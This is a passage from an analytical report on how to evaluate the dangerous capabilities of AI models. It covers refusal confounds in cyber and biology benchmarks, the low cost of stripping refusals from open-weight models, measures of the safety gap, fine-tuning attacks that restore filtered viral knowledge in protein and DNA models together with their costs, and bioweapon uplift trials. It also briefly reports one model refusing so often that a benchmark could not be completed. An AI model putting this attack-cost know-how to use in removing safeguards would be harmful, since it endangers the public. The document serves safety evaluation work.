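The nonprofit SaferAI also tested GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks and biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it.

No scoring rule can fix such a comparison, as an invented example shows. Suppose a closed model could solve 60 of 100 tasks but refuses 80 and solves 12 of the 20 it attempts. An open model refuses none and solves 40. If the evaluator counts refusals as failures, the closed model scores 12% and looks much weaker than the open one. If the evaluator drops the refused tasks, the closed model scores 60%, which matches its true ability in this case. But a model may refuse the harder tasks, or those that look most like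 real attacks, and then its score on the tasks it attempts would not show how well it could do on the rest.

Testing a helpful-only version of each model would keep refusals from being mistaken for a lack of ability. CAISI's arrangement, which turns off the filters but leaves the trained refusals in place, helps only if the filters caused the refusals. An evaluator with neither version can still report how often each model refused, but should not rank the two models by ability.

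The same caution applies to Z.ai's results for its next model, GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's filters stop the public version of Fable 5 from doing most cyber work, so a score from that version would understate the model's ability. Both closed models beat GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, which suggests that refusals did not invalidate every comparison.

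Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities by having it practise in controlled environments. OpenAI had trained gpt-oss in a similar way to imitate what an attacker might do with the model. Tests of GLM-5.2 as released could not have shown how much this kind of training would add to its abilities.

### What it costs to remove the safeguards

Tests of an open-weight model as released may not show what most people could get from it, because removing its refusals appears not to take rare skill or a large budget. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, tried removing refusals from several open-weight models. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biotechnology, calls removing the safeguards "pretty trivial and low-cost" in an interview with RAND, and says that many capable actors could obtain a strong open-weight model and strip out its refusals.

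Guerra also says that the models' capabilities were quite comparable to those of frontier models, which seems to conflict with lags of several months. This is probably because the gap depends on the kind of test. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Opus 4.8 scored 90.9% on a set of graduate-level science questions, while Opus 4.8 was far ahead on ExploitBench. Someone who mainly wants answers to scientific questions may therefore lose little by using an open-weight model.

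Guerra cautions that getting information from a model is one small step towards a biological attack. An attacker would still have to obtain materials, then make, test and release the agent. She adds that how much a model would help with the whole process is hard to test. RAND's finding is strong evidence that refusals in downloaded weights are a weak barrier, but it doesn't show how much harm would follow from removing them.

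### Measuring the safety gap

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, published software that tests an open-weight model before and after removing its safeguards (*The Safety Gap Toolkit*, 2025). They define a model's effective dangerous capability as its ability to give accurate, usable instructions in response to harmful requests. The safety gap is the difference in this capability between the two versions, and it measures how much the model's refusals hold back.

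To measure this directly, an evaluator would need a set of realistic dangerous requests with answers checked by experts. Dombrowski and colleagues know of no such set and point out that publishing one could itself be a security risk. They therefore measure two things separately. Accuracy is the share of correct answers on a multiple-choice test of related knowledge, and compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers. They multiply the two:

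effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance.

For example, a hypothetical model might answer 70% of the knowledge questions correctly and comply with 5% of dangerous requests, for a score of 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035. After someone removes its refusals, its accuracy falls to 68% and its compliance rises to 95%, so its score is 0.68 × 0.95 = 0.646. The safety gap is the difference between the two scores, 0.611. The altered model's score is about 18 times as high, but a test of knowledge alone would have shown only a small decline.

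Multiplying the two numbers assumes that a model is equally likely to be right on the requests it answers and the ones it refuses. This assumption matters little when compliance is close to 0 or 1. Suppose the invented model is given 100 dangerous requests. Before the change, it could answer 70 correctly but responds to only five, so between zero and five of its replies are correct. After the change, it could answer 68 correctly and responds to 95, so between 63 and 68 of its replies are correct. The true gap is therefore between 0.58 and 0.68, close to the estimate of 0.611.

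The assumption matters much more for a model that answers half of the questions. With 70% accuracy, the formula gives 0.35, but the true figure could be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.50. It would be near the bottom of that range if the model refused mainly the questions it could answer correctly.

Lucky guesses also inflate the score. If each question has four options, random guessing gets about 25% right. Removing the refusals of a model that only guesses would raise its score from 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125 to 0.25 × 0.95 = 0.2375, a gap of 0.225 that reflects no dangerous knowledge. An evaluator could correct for this by measuring accuracy above chance. Even then, choosing the right option from a list is easier than writing instructions that work, which is one reason Dombrowski and colleagues call their measure a proxy.

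They applied it to models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, and found that the gap grew with size. The formula helps explain this, because if removing refusals raises compliance by a similar amount in every model, the gap is largest where accuracy is highest. These models are now old, but by the same reasoning, testing only the released version probably becomes more misleading as open-weight models improve.

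People can also weaken safeguards by accident. Fine-tuning a model on harmless material sometimes makes it more willing to answer dangerous requests, so a company may publish a customised version that is less guarded than the original. Dombrowski and colleagues include a test for this case as well as for deliberate removal of safeguards.

A model can have a small safety gap and still be unsafe. A model with 70% accuracy that never refuses would score 0.70 both before and after its refusals were removed, for a gap of zero. GLM-5.2 is close to this case in exploit development, where CAISI saw no refusals. Removing refusals would probably change its score there very little, and an evaluator would learn more by giving the model better tools or training it further.

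In biology, GLM-5.2 refused some sensitive questions but answered more of them than the American models did. CAISI's biology test recorded whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct, so nobody can calculate the safety gap from it. A helpful-only version of GLM-5.2 would be most informative here, and CAISI could have made one from the weights it had already downloaded.

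## Models trained without dangerous data, and whether fine-tuning restores the ability

A developer can also leave hazardous material out of a model's training data. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, filtered out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons at Anthropic. This reduced accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% relative to a random-guessing baseline, and the model kept its useful abilities.

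A helpful-only version of a model trained without dangerous data would reveal little, because the model has little dangerous knowledge. But anyone who downloads the weights can train the model on the missing material, so an evaluator has to do the same and plot test scores against training effort. The curve shows how much further training the safeguard withstands before the ability returns.

This kind of test is especially important for specialised biological models, which take a DNA or protein sequence and predict missing parts of it or the effect of a change. They don't hold conversations, so they have no refusals to remove. According to Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, only 1.4% of biological AI models that are not language models have documented safeguards, compared with 95% of the leading language models.

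### Reading a durability curve

The best comparison for a filtered model is an unfiltered twin, a model with the same design and the same amount of training whose developers left nothing out. Let F(0) be the filtered model's score before the attack, F(t) its score after an amount t of further training, and U the twin's score. The share of the lost ability that has come back is then

recovered share = (F(t) − F(0)) / (U − F(0)).

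Suppose the twin scores 45 on a test and the filtered model scores 35. If the filtered model reaches 40 after a day of training, it has recovered half of the lost ability. Without a twin, the evaluator would know that the model had gained five points, but not what share of the lost ability that was.

If the fine-tuned model reaches its twin's score, the amount of fine-tuning used is an upper limit on what is needed to restore the ability, since a better method might need less. A model that is still below its twin when the experiment stops provides weaker evidence, because the result shows only that one method with one dataset fell short with that amount of fine-tuning.

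### Deep Ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, some with documents related to biological threats and some without. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens of text. The researchers flagged any document that contained at least two of about 6,000 technical terms, then tested two filters. The stricter filter removed every flagged document, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. The milder filter also removed every flagged document in the main stage, but in the final stage it used a small classifier to review the flagged documents and removed about 5% of all documents in that stage.

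The keyword list removed far more than it needed to. It caught 98% of the relevant documents in a labelled test set, but only about half of the documents it flagged were relevant. The filtered models still did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, and filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of harmless multiple-choice questions on biology related to weapons. Many of the questions were easy to guess. Always picking the longest answer scored 46%, and on nearly a third of the questions, three other models all chose correctly from the answer options alone. With those questions removed, the unfiltered model scored 43.2%, while the filtered models scored 34.7% (strict) and 33.9% (mild). Random guessing scores 25%, so filtering removed about half of the unfiltered model's advantage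 over chance. In a second format, where the model rates each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models did no better than chance.

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which developers add after the main training to scramble the model's internal processing when a dangerous topic comes up. The two safeguards worked about equally well at first. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores on the biology questions did not change.

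To imitate an attacker, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on about 24,000 scientific papers covering the filtered subjects. The training ran for 10,000 steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights) and used about 300 million tokens. They report that the filtered models resisted the attack throughout and withstood more than ten times as much hostile training as earlier safeguards. The longest attack in the ten earlier studies they list ran for 3,000 steps.

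The phrase "resistant up to 10,000 steps" doesn't specify how much ability has returned by then. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, say the same experiment shows that up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning restore the lost performance. They estimate that such a run costs about $50 in computing for someone who already has suitable data.

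O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 fine-tuning steps is not many, since anyone able to run a hundred could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good training data to be the greater obstacle. WMDP's datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, although they also cover subjects other than biology.

The filtered models could still use information that someone gave them. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the abstract with the question. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of safeguards held up when someone both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. A person who can find the right paper could also read it without the model, so this weakness matters most when the paper is hard to understand.

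Filtering also seems to be better at keeping knowledge out of a model than at preventing unwanted behaviour. In a smaller experiment with 1.7-billion-parameter models, removing toxic and harmful text from the training data made it only slightly harder to retrain a model to comply with harmful requests. Complying is a behaviour that a model can learn from very little data.

Training the twin takes the most computing in this kind of test. Each 6.9-billion-parameter model took about 15,600 hours of chip time to train, while one attack took roughly ten hours. Developers of much larger models are unlikely to train a second one just for comparison. They could train small twins and look for a trend, but they would need to know how the results change with model size.

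### The ESM-2 protein models

Maiwald and colleagues, including researchers from AISI and SecureBio, studied the effect of model size using ESM-2, a widely used design for protein models. Proteins are chains of amino acids, and the models learn from protein sequences by predicting hidden amino acids. The team trained models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Some were trained on all of the roughly 50 million sequences. For others, the researchers removed proteins from virus families that infect humans (0.1% of the sequences), proteins from wider groups of viruses, or all viral proteins and their close relatives (4.8%).

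Filtering had a greater effect on larger models because they would have learned more from the missing data. One test compares a model's ranking of mutations with laboratory measurements, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. From the smallest model size to the largest, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered model but only 0.071 for the one trained without viral proteins. On other proteins, both scores rose by about 0.23.

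However, the effect of filtering varied widely between virus families. At the largest size, one family accounted for most of the loss on this test, and filtering made almost no difference for some others. A developer that reported only the average would overstate its protection against those families.

The researchers then fine-tuned filtered models on about 435,000 viral sequences that the filter had removed. They counted a model as recovered at the first check where it matched its unfiltered counterpart. The table shows how much computing recovery took for the models with the widest filter. An exaFLOP is 10^18 calculations, and the costs assume the researchers' price of $4 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip. The table gives ranges because the researchers checked the models only at intervals.

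| Parameters | Predicting hidden amino acids | Cost | Predicting effects of mutations | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 exaFLOPs | $1–1.50 | Under 0.15 exaFLOPs | Under $0.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 exaFLOPs | $14–15 | 0.6–1.2 exaFLOPs | $2–4 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 exaFLOPs | $47–79 | 4.8–7.1 exaFLOPs | $16–23 |

The highest figure, about $80, is for the slowest case. For the model with 650 million parameters, restoring the ability to predict proteins from viruses on official biosecurity lists took about a third of the computing in the table's first column. A safety filter is mainly meant to cover these proteins.

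Cost rises with model size, but not at a steady rate. Going from 150 million to 650 million parameters multiplied the cost of the first task by 9 to 16. A similar proportional increase, to 3 billion, multiplied it by 3 to 6. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models, but these figures are too irregular to predict the size at which that would happen.

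The model recovered on average, but not on every test. When fine-tuning ended, it still scored up to 0.136 below its twin on individual mutation tests, about as much as the average loss from filtering at the largest size. It was still a close substitute for its twin in further use, since their average scores stayed within 0.005 of each other when the researchers trained both on laboratory measurements.

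Even data that the filter had allowed restored some of the ability. When the researchers trained a filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins alone, its score on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the twin's original score. But the same training also improved the twin, which remained 0.091 ahead, so the gap between the two models shrank by only about a fifth.

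The first figure shows how far the model has regained the ability the developer tried to remove, and the second shows how much the filter still hinders an attacker who would have fine-tuned the model anyway.

The researchers trained the models for fewer steps than the original ESM-2, and the effect of filtering was still growing when they stopped, so a fully trained model might lose more of the ability. On the other hand, they tried only one way of restoring the ability, and another may need fewer resources. They also trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so chance could explain some of the differences between sizes.

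### BioRiskEval

*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) tested the data filtering of Evo 2, a downloadable model that learns from DNA. Evo 2's developers left out of its training data viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The paper's test suite, BioRiskEval, measures how well a model predicts the sequences of viruses that infect humans, the effects of mutations in them, and their virulence.

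For the first measure, the researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on related viruses and tested it on a species they had left out of that data. After 50 steps, the model predicted that species as well as it predicted harmless DNA of a kind included in its original training data. This took 0.72 hours on an H100 chip and cost about $3 at the price above.

Recovery was much harder when the researchers held back a whole genus, the next wider group. In one family of viruses, 1,000 steps of fine-tuning reduced the model's average prediction error by about 20%, but the error was still higher than on harmless DNA. In another family, 2,000 steps made no significant difference.

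An evaluator who looked only at Evo 2's ordinary output would have found almost no ability on the mutation tests, where its average correlation with laboratory results was 0.034. Fine-tuning for 2,000 steps raised this to 0.164 and took 28.9 hours of chip time, or about $116. The researchers got nearly the same result, up to 0.159, without changing the weights. They used a linear probe, a simple formula that turns a model's internal activity into a prediction, and fitted it to a few thousand laboratory measurements.

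The probe learned something from the measurements themselves, so its score does not reflect only what Evo 2 had learned. To check this, Wei and colleagues fitted the same kind of probe to an ordinary language model of similar size. Evo 2's result was 53% higher, so some of the useful information came from its training on DNA.

There is no version of Evo 2 trained on unfiltered data. The researchers compared it mainly with ESM-2, which was trained on viral data but learns from proteins and differs in many other ways. BioRiskEval therefore shows that fine-tuning and probing can improve Evo 2's scores with little compute, but not what share of the lost ability they restore. A correlation of 0.16 is also modest, and Wei and colleagues say people could not readily exploit the model's current abilities for harm.

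### Why the studies seem to disagree

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues call filtering resistant to tampering, while Maiwald and colleagues say it is not durable. Yet the attacks behind these conclusions used about the same amount of computing. By the common rule of thumb of six calculations per parameter per training token, the full attack in *Deep Ignorance* took about 13 exaFLOPs, and the largest ESM-2 model regained the ability after 14 to 24.

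Much of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as durable. O'Brien and colleagues compare filtering with safeguards that fail within a few hundred fine-tuning steps, and filtering does very well by that standard. Maiwald and colleagues judge it by whether an attacker could afford to undo it, which almost anyone could at $80.

Access to relevant data explains another part. The ESM-2 attack used the sequences that the filter had removed, which are mostly public and already in a form that the model can use. In the Evo 2 experiments, the researchers varied how closely the data matched the target, and results ranged from recovery in under an hour to no significant recovery in 2,000 steps. The ESM-2 results agree with this, since removing some families of viruses had little effect on the model's ability on the families that remained. An attacker who lacks data on the right family may therefore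 gain little from fine-tuning, however much computing power they can buy.

The text models in *Deep Ignorance* were slow to recover even though their attack data included papers used to write the test questions, so poor data cannot explain the delay. The kind of learning may matter more. Related proteins share patterns, so a model can improve on many of them at once, while learning a fact about one experiment may help little with the next. This difference would make text models slower to retrain, but none of the studies tested it directly. Slower retraining also would not protect a text model from an attacker who supplies the relevant paper in the prompt.

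How much a model seems to recover depends on the measure, even within a single study. The largest ESM-2 model needed about a third as much computing to regain its ability to predict mutations as it did to regain its ability to predict hidden amino acids. In Evo 2, a short round of fine-tuning on influenza sequences greatly improved the model's predictions of those sequences, but barely changed how well a probe could predict virulence. An evaluator who tracked only one of these scores could conclude that a filter had failed completely or that it was still working, depending on the score.

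### What a durability claim needs to state

The claim that a model "resists fine-tuning" is of little use unless the developer names the ability and the test, and gives the scores of the filtered model and an otherwise identical unfiltered one. The developer also needs to describe the attack, including the method, the amount of computing, the training data and what that data would cost to collect, and to state the score at which the ability counts as restored. If the experiment ended before the model reached that score, readers need to know how far its score had risen and whether it was still rising.

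The claim should also cover ways around the filter that don't involve fine-tuning. This means testing a text model with relevant documents in the prompt, and fitting a probe to a biological model's internal activity.

Even a complete claim of this kind describes only ability relative to an unfiltered model. A filtered model that has fully recovered is as capable as its unfiltered counterpart, which may not be dangerous. Maiwald and colleagues note that ESM-2 models are relatively poor at predicting viral proteins even without filtering, and that no benchmark yet converts such scores into a level of biological risk. A developer therefore also has to assess the unfiltered model, because if it is below the capability threshold, it matters little how fast the filtered model regains the ability.

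In the ESM-2 study, a filtered model with 3 billion parameters matched its unfiltered counterpart at predicting hidden amino acids in viral proteins after 12 to 20 hours of fine-tuning on one H100 chip, using 435,000 public sequences. If a developer reports figures like these, readers can compare them with a threat model. This filter might stop someone who doesn't know how to fine-tune a model, but it would barely delay a trained biologist with a programmer's help. The developer would have a much stronger case for releasing the weights if the filtered model still did much worse than the unfiltered one after a million dollars' worth of training on the best data specialists could assemble.

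## Human uplift trials and the model version participants use

A fine-tuned or helpful-only model is dangerous only if people can do more with it than without it. A model's test scores can't show this, because the tests don't involve a person using the model. Researchers therefore run uplift trials, in which one group gets a model and the internet, a control group gets only the internet, and both attempt the same task. They assign participants at random, so that the most skilled are unlikely to end up mostly in one group, and graders mark the work without knowing which group produced it.

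Uplift can be a difference or a ratio. If the control group averages C and the group with the model averages M, then

difference = M − C, and ratio = M / C.

In the earlier school example, pupils averaged 60 marks without the chatbot and 75 with it, a difference of 15 marks and a ratio of 1.25. The two measures can rank results in opposite orders. Raising a success rate from 1% to 4% gives a ratio of 4, while raising it from 50% to 80% gives a ratio of 1.6. But if a thousand people made the attempt, the first change would add 30 successes and the second 300.

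Both measures depend on the control group's resources as much as on the version of the model. If the pupils without the chatbot had also lacked a search engine and averaged 40, the same chatbot would have shown an uplift of 35 marks. Anthropic argues that a trial should compare a model with the most easily accessible alternative, which it takes to be the internet. The internet now includes other AI models, so researchers have to decide whether to block them. Blocking them lets researchers measure the help that people get from AI in general, while allowing them shows only what one model adds to the others.

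In 2026 Anthropic said it measures uplift against the tools available in 2023, when AI models were much weaker. A fixed baseline guards against a problem with marginal risk that Wallace and colleagues raised, where each new model looks harmless compared with the previous one.

### Trials of written plans

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an early trial with 50 biology experts and 50 students. Half of each group could use GPT-4. Outside experts graded the accuracy of the answers blind on a ten-point scale. GPT-4 raised the biology experts' average score by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons it made.

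The experts used a research-only version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the standard version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals. The experts may have gained more because they knew more biology or because their model refused less, and the trial can't separate these explanations. Giving both versions to both groups would have separated them, but OpenAI restricted the research-only version to vetted experts, whom it monitored at a secure site. OpenAI also gave neither version a browser or other tools, and acknowledged that tools could have made GPT-4 noticeably more useful.

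Human uplift trials were still rare in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared seven developers and credited only Anthropic with one. In that trial, which was part of the testing of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The participants with a model used Claude with its research tools available and its safeguards removed.

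The control group averaged 25%, the group using Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, and the group using the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%. Anthropic reports ratios to the control score of 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for Sonnet 4. The Sonnet 4 group used an earlier snapshot that Anthropic thought was probably weaker than the released model, so the Sonnet 4 ratio may be too low. Every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure, so even the higher-scoring plans were not workable.

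Anthropic had decided that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 would add significant risk. Opus 4 was below the lower limit, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out the need for stronger safeguards. This caution was sensible because a ratio from such small groups can easily shift. If the control group had averaged 20% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been 3.15. The upper limit was of no use in this trial. With the control group at 25% and scores capped at 100%, the ratio could not have gone above 4, however dangerous the model was.

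### Creating a plan and improving one

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model helps people who are starting from nothing and how much it helps people who already have a plan, since it may help one group but not the other. The researchers, from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, recruited 527 people with little or no training in the relevant science. The participants wrote plans for hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and experts graded the plans without knowing who had used a model.

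One group planned with the model from the start, a second planned without it, and a third planned without it on the first day and revised the plan with it on the second day. Comparing first-day plans written with and without the model measures uplift in creating a plan, and comparing the third group's two drafts measures uplift in improving one.

Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if the same measure rose in both comparisons, by a statistically significant amount and by at least a tenth of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 100%, that is 10 percentage points, so a rise from 2% to 8% would not count, even though it is a fourfold increase. Under Anthropic's limits for Opus 4, which were set mainly as ratios, such a rise would have been a cause for concern.

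| Type of weapon | Plans for which experts rated the model's instruction expert-level or better | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No |
| Biological | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | No |

The chemical and radiological results show why a trial needs a control group. The model's instruction was about equally good in both areas, but it made a material difference only to the radiological plans. Rating the instruction measures what the model can explain, but participants without the model may have found much of the same information online.

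The model did not improve the science in the chemical weapons plans. When people used it to revise an existing plan, it improved some of the practical, non-scientific parts by an amount close to the threshold. This second finding is weak because the trial had no comparison group that revised plans with only the internet, and a second day of work would probably have improved the plans anyway.

Chemical weapons have otherwise had far less of this testing than biological ones. When Anthropic released Opus 4, it ran no chemical evaluations of its own and relied on analysis by the British and American government institutes. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had two experts in chemical weapons defence probe the model, and reports that their impressions matched those of the biologists. The LessWrong post *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* reports three chemical weapons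 experts for that later model. Panels this small can find particular dangers but cannot reliably estimate uplift.

The trial by Gupta and colleagues used a pre-release model that the paper does not name. Because of the radiological result, the developer updated the model's content filter and trained it further against the kinds of help the trial had identified. In a retest, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. The retest supports releasing the model with those safeguards, but someone who removed them might still get the help the first trial measured.

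### Answering questions and working in a laboratory

The trials described above graded written plans. Two studies from February 2026 tested novices with many of the same mid-2025 models and got very different results. One used computer-based tasks, and the other took place in a laboratory.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tests and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. The novices got about 5% right without a model and over 17% with one. On three of the four tests that had expert scores, novices with models beat experts who had only the internet.

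The paper describes this as being 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but the figure is a ratio of odds, where the odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p). A 5% chance has odds of about 0.053, and multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives 0.219, or a chance of about 18%. The ordinary ratio of the two accuracies is about 3.4. The 4.16 is not directly comparable with the 2.53 from Anthropic's trial, which is a different quantity.

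The participants used models with safeguards in place, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers added Claude Opus 4 after it came out halfway through the study, but only 11% of participants used it. According to the abstract, 89.6% reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. The claim in the body of the paper is weaker. There, 89.6% gave no indication of difficulty, which would include anyone who met a refusal and didn't mention it. Still, refusals seem unlikely to have held most participants back, so a helpful-only version might not have raised their scores much.

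Many participants could have got more help from their models. On a molecular biology test, for example, models by themselves scored 49%, while novices using models scored 25%. A trial therefore measures how much a version helps its particular participants, and more practised users might show a larger uplift with the same version.

On one long virology task, the novices with models scored 53%, no better than the control group's 58%. The researchers had given everyone the scientific paper on which the task was based, and they suspect this removed the step where a model would have helped most, finding the right source. That explanation is uncertain because they had also left out part of the instructions by mistake, and some models refused.

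Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the laboratory trial and reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 novices worked through five tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus. The tasks used a harmless virus. Nobody taught the participants the techniques, and the researchers blocked AI tools for the control group, including the AI summaries in search engines.

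The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Too few people succeeded to conclude that models made no difference. Two more successes among people with models would have put that group ahead. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. They calculated afterwards that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

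The researchers therefore also pooled all five tasks, and estimated that models make a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range is consistent with anything from a moderate hindrance to a large benefit, though a benefit is more likely. People with models also got further through the tasks, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps they tracked.

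Participants could switch freely among models from the Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 series, the Gemini 2.5 series and several OpenAI models, including o3. GPT-5 became available for the last 12 of the 39 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five. The result therefore reflects a changing selection of models and can't be attributed to any one version.

All the models ran without their safety filters. Hong and colleagues don't describe them as helpful-only, so the refusals trained into the weights were presumably still there, but they probably mattered little because the tasks were harmless. A version that refused less would not have fixed the problems the researchers describe. Models often gave wrong answers about which DNA sequences and materials to use, and 40% of the participants with models never uploaded an image for analysis. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single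 model.

| Trial | Safeguards on the model | What the score measures | Without model | With model | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4 | Removed | Quality of a written plan | 25% | 63% | 38 points | 2.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | In place | Correct answers | About 5% | Over 17% | About 12 points | About 3.4 |
| Hong and colleagues | Filters off | People who completed three laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.8 |

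Hong and colleagues found much less uplift than Zhang and colleagues did, even though Hong's participants used models without filters. This suggests that safeguards were not the main limit on uplift. The type of task probably explains most of the gap, since laboratory work demands manual skill and judgment that are hard to learn from text. The laboratory trial was also too small to measure a moderate uplift precisely, so the true gap could be narrower than the table shows.

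Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, partly because better software around the models could make them more useful. Their study also left out important parts of a real project, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

### Why a trial covers few versions

Running an automated test on ten versions of a model costs little more than ten times as much as running it on one. Human trials are much harder to repeat. The 153 participants in the laboratory trial spent a total of more than 22,000 hours in the lab, and the trial made one comparison, between people with access to models and people without it.

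Comparing two versions with each other takes even more people, because the difference is likely to be smaller. For a trial that measures success rates p₁ and p₂, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 8.6 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The constant 8.6 corresponds to a 90% chance of detecting a real difference in a one-sided test with a 5% risk of a false alarm. For the success rates Hong and colleagues expected, 18.8% and 40.4%, the formula gives a little over 70 people per group, close to the roughly 75 they planned for. If 30% of novices would succeed with the released version and 40% with a helpful-only version, detecting that difference would take about 390 people per group.

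OpenAI points out that every trial on biological threats exposes a new group of people to dangerous information, which is partly why it limited the number of participants. Using a version without refusals makes this problem worse and also requires tighter security.

Anthropic compared models in a trial for Mythos Preview, but the groups were very small. Biologists with doctorates each wrote a protocol for a difficult virology procedure, and graders counted how many of 18 possible critical failures each protocol contained. Six biologists had only the internet, ten had Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview. In five further runs, Mythos Preview worked alone.

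The Mythos Preview group averaged 4.3 critical failures and the Opus 4.6 group averaged 6.6. People using the older Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 in an earlier trial, but this is weak evidence that Opus 4.5 is more helpful than Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours of work over four days, while the later groups had only three days, and with about ten people in each group, chance could account for much of the gap. Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 without human help, so the biologists seem to have added little to the model's performance in this trial.

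Large trials also take so long that developers have replaced the models by the time the results appear. Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025, almost nine months before Hong and colleagues published their results, and released Opus 4.6 in the month they published. The standard GPT-4 in OpenAI's trial was a version from June 2023, about seven months old at publication. Developers can publish a trial together with the model it tested, as Anthropic did for Opus 4, but then they only have time to test small groups.

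*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees with Anthropic that the model probably can't yet give substantial help with novel weapons. It objects that this judgment relies heavily on a few experts, possibly fewer than ten, who may not work fast enough as model progress speeds up. The reviewers want more experts and outside checks, and new automated tests aimed at the hardest steps in making a weapon.

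### Carrying a result over to an untested version

Most versions of a model never get a human trial, so evaluators compare them with one that did by running the same automated tests, called proxy evaluations, on both. If the version in the trial helped participants little, a version that scores no higher would probably help people little too. If it helped participants a lot, a version that scores at least as high would probably also help people a lot.

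Hong and colleagues' finding of a small uplift can extend to models weaker than those of mid-2025, but it does not show that uplift is small for the much stronger models released since. Anthropic's finding for Opus 4 supports treating later, stronger Claude models as at least as helpful with known weapons when their safeguards are removed.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran the human trials on a helpful-only version of an earlier snapshot, as it had for Opus 4.6, and used automated tests as proxies to argue that the released model had similar abilities. This argument works only if the automated tests measure the same abilities that help people in a trial. The Opus 4 system card allows a rough check, because it reports both automated test and human trial results for three models.

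| Model | Uplift ratio in the planning trial | Long virology task | Weapons questions answered better than experts (of 33) | Creative biology questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1.53 | Below 0.55 | 18 | 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.70 | 0.55 | 17 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.53 | 0.83 | 17 | 0.45 |

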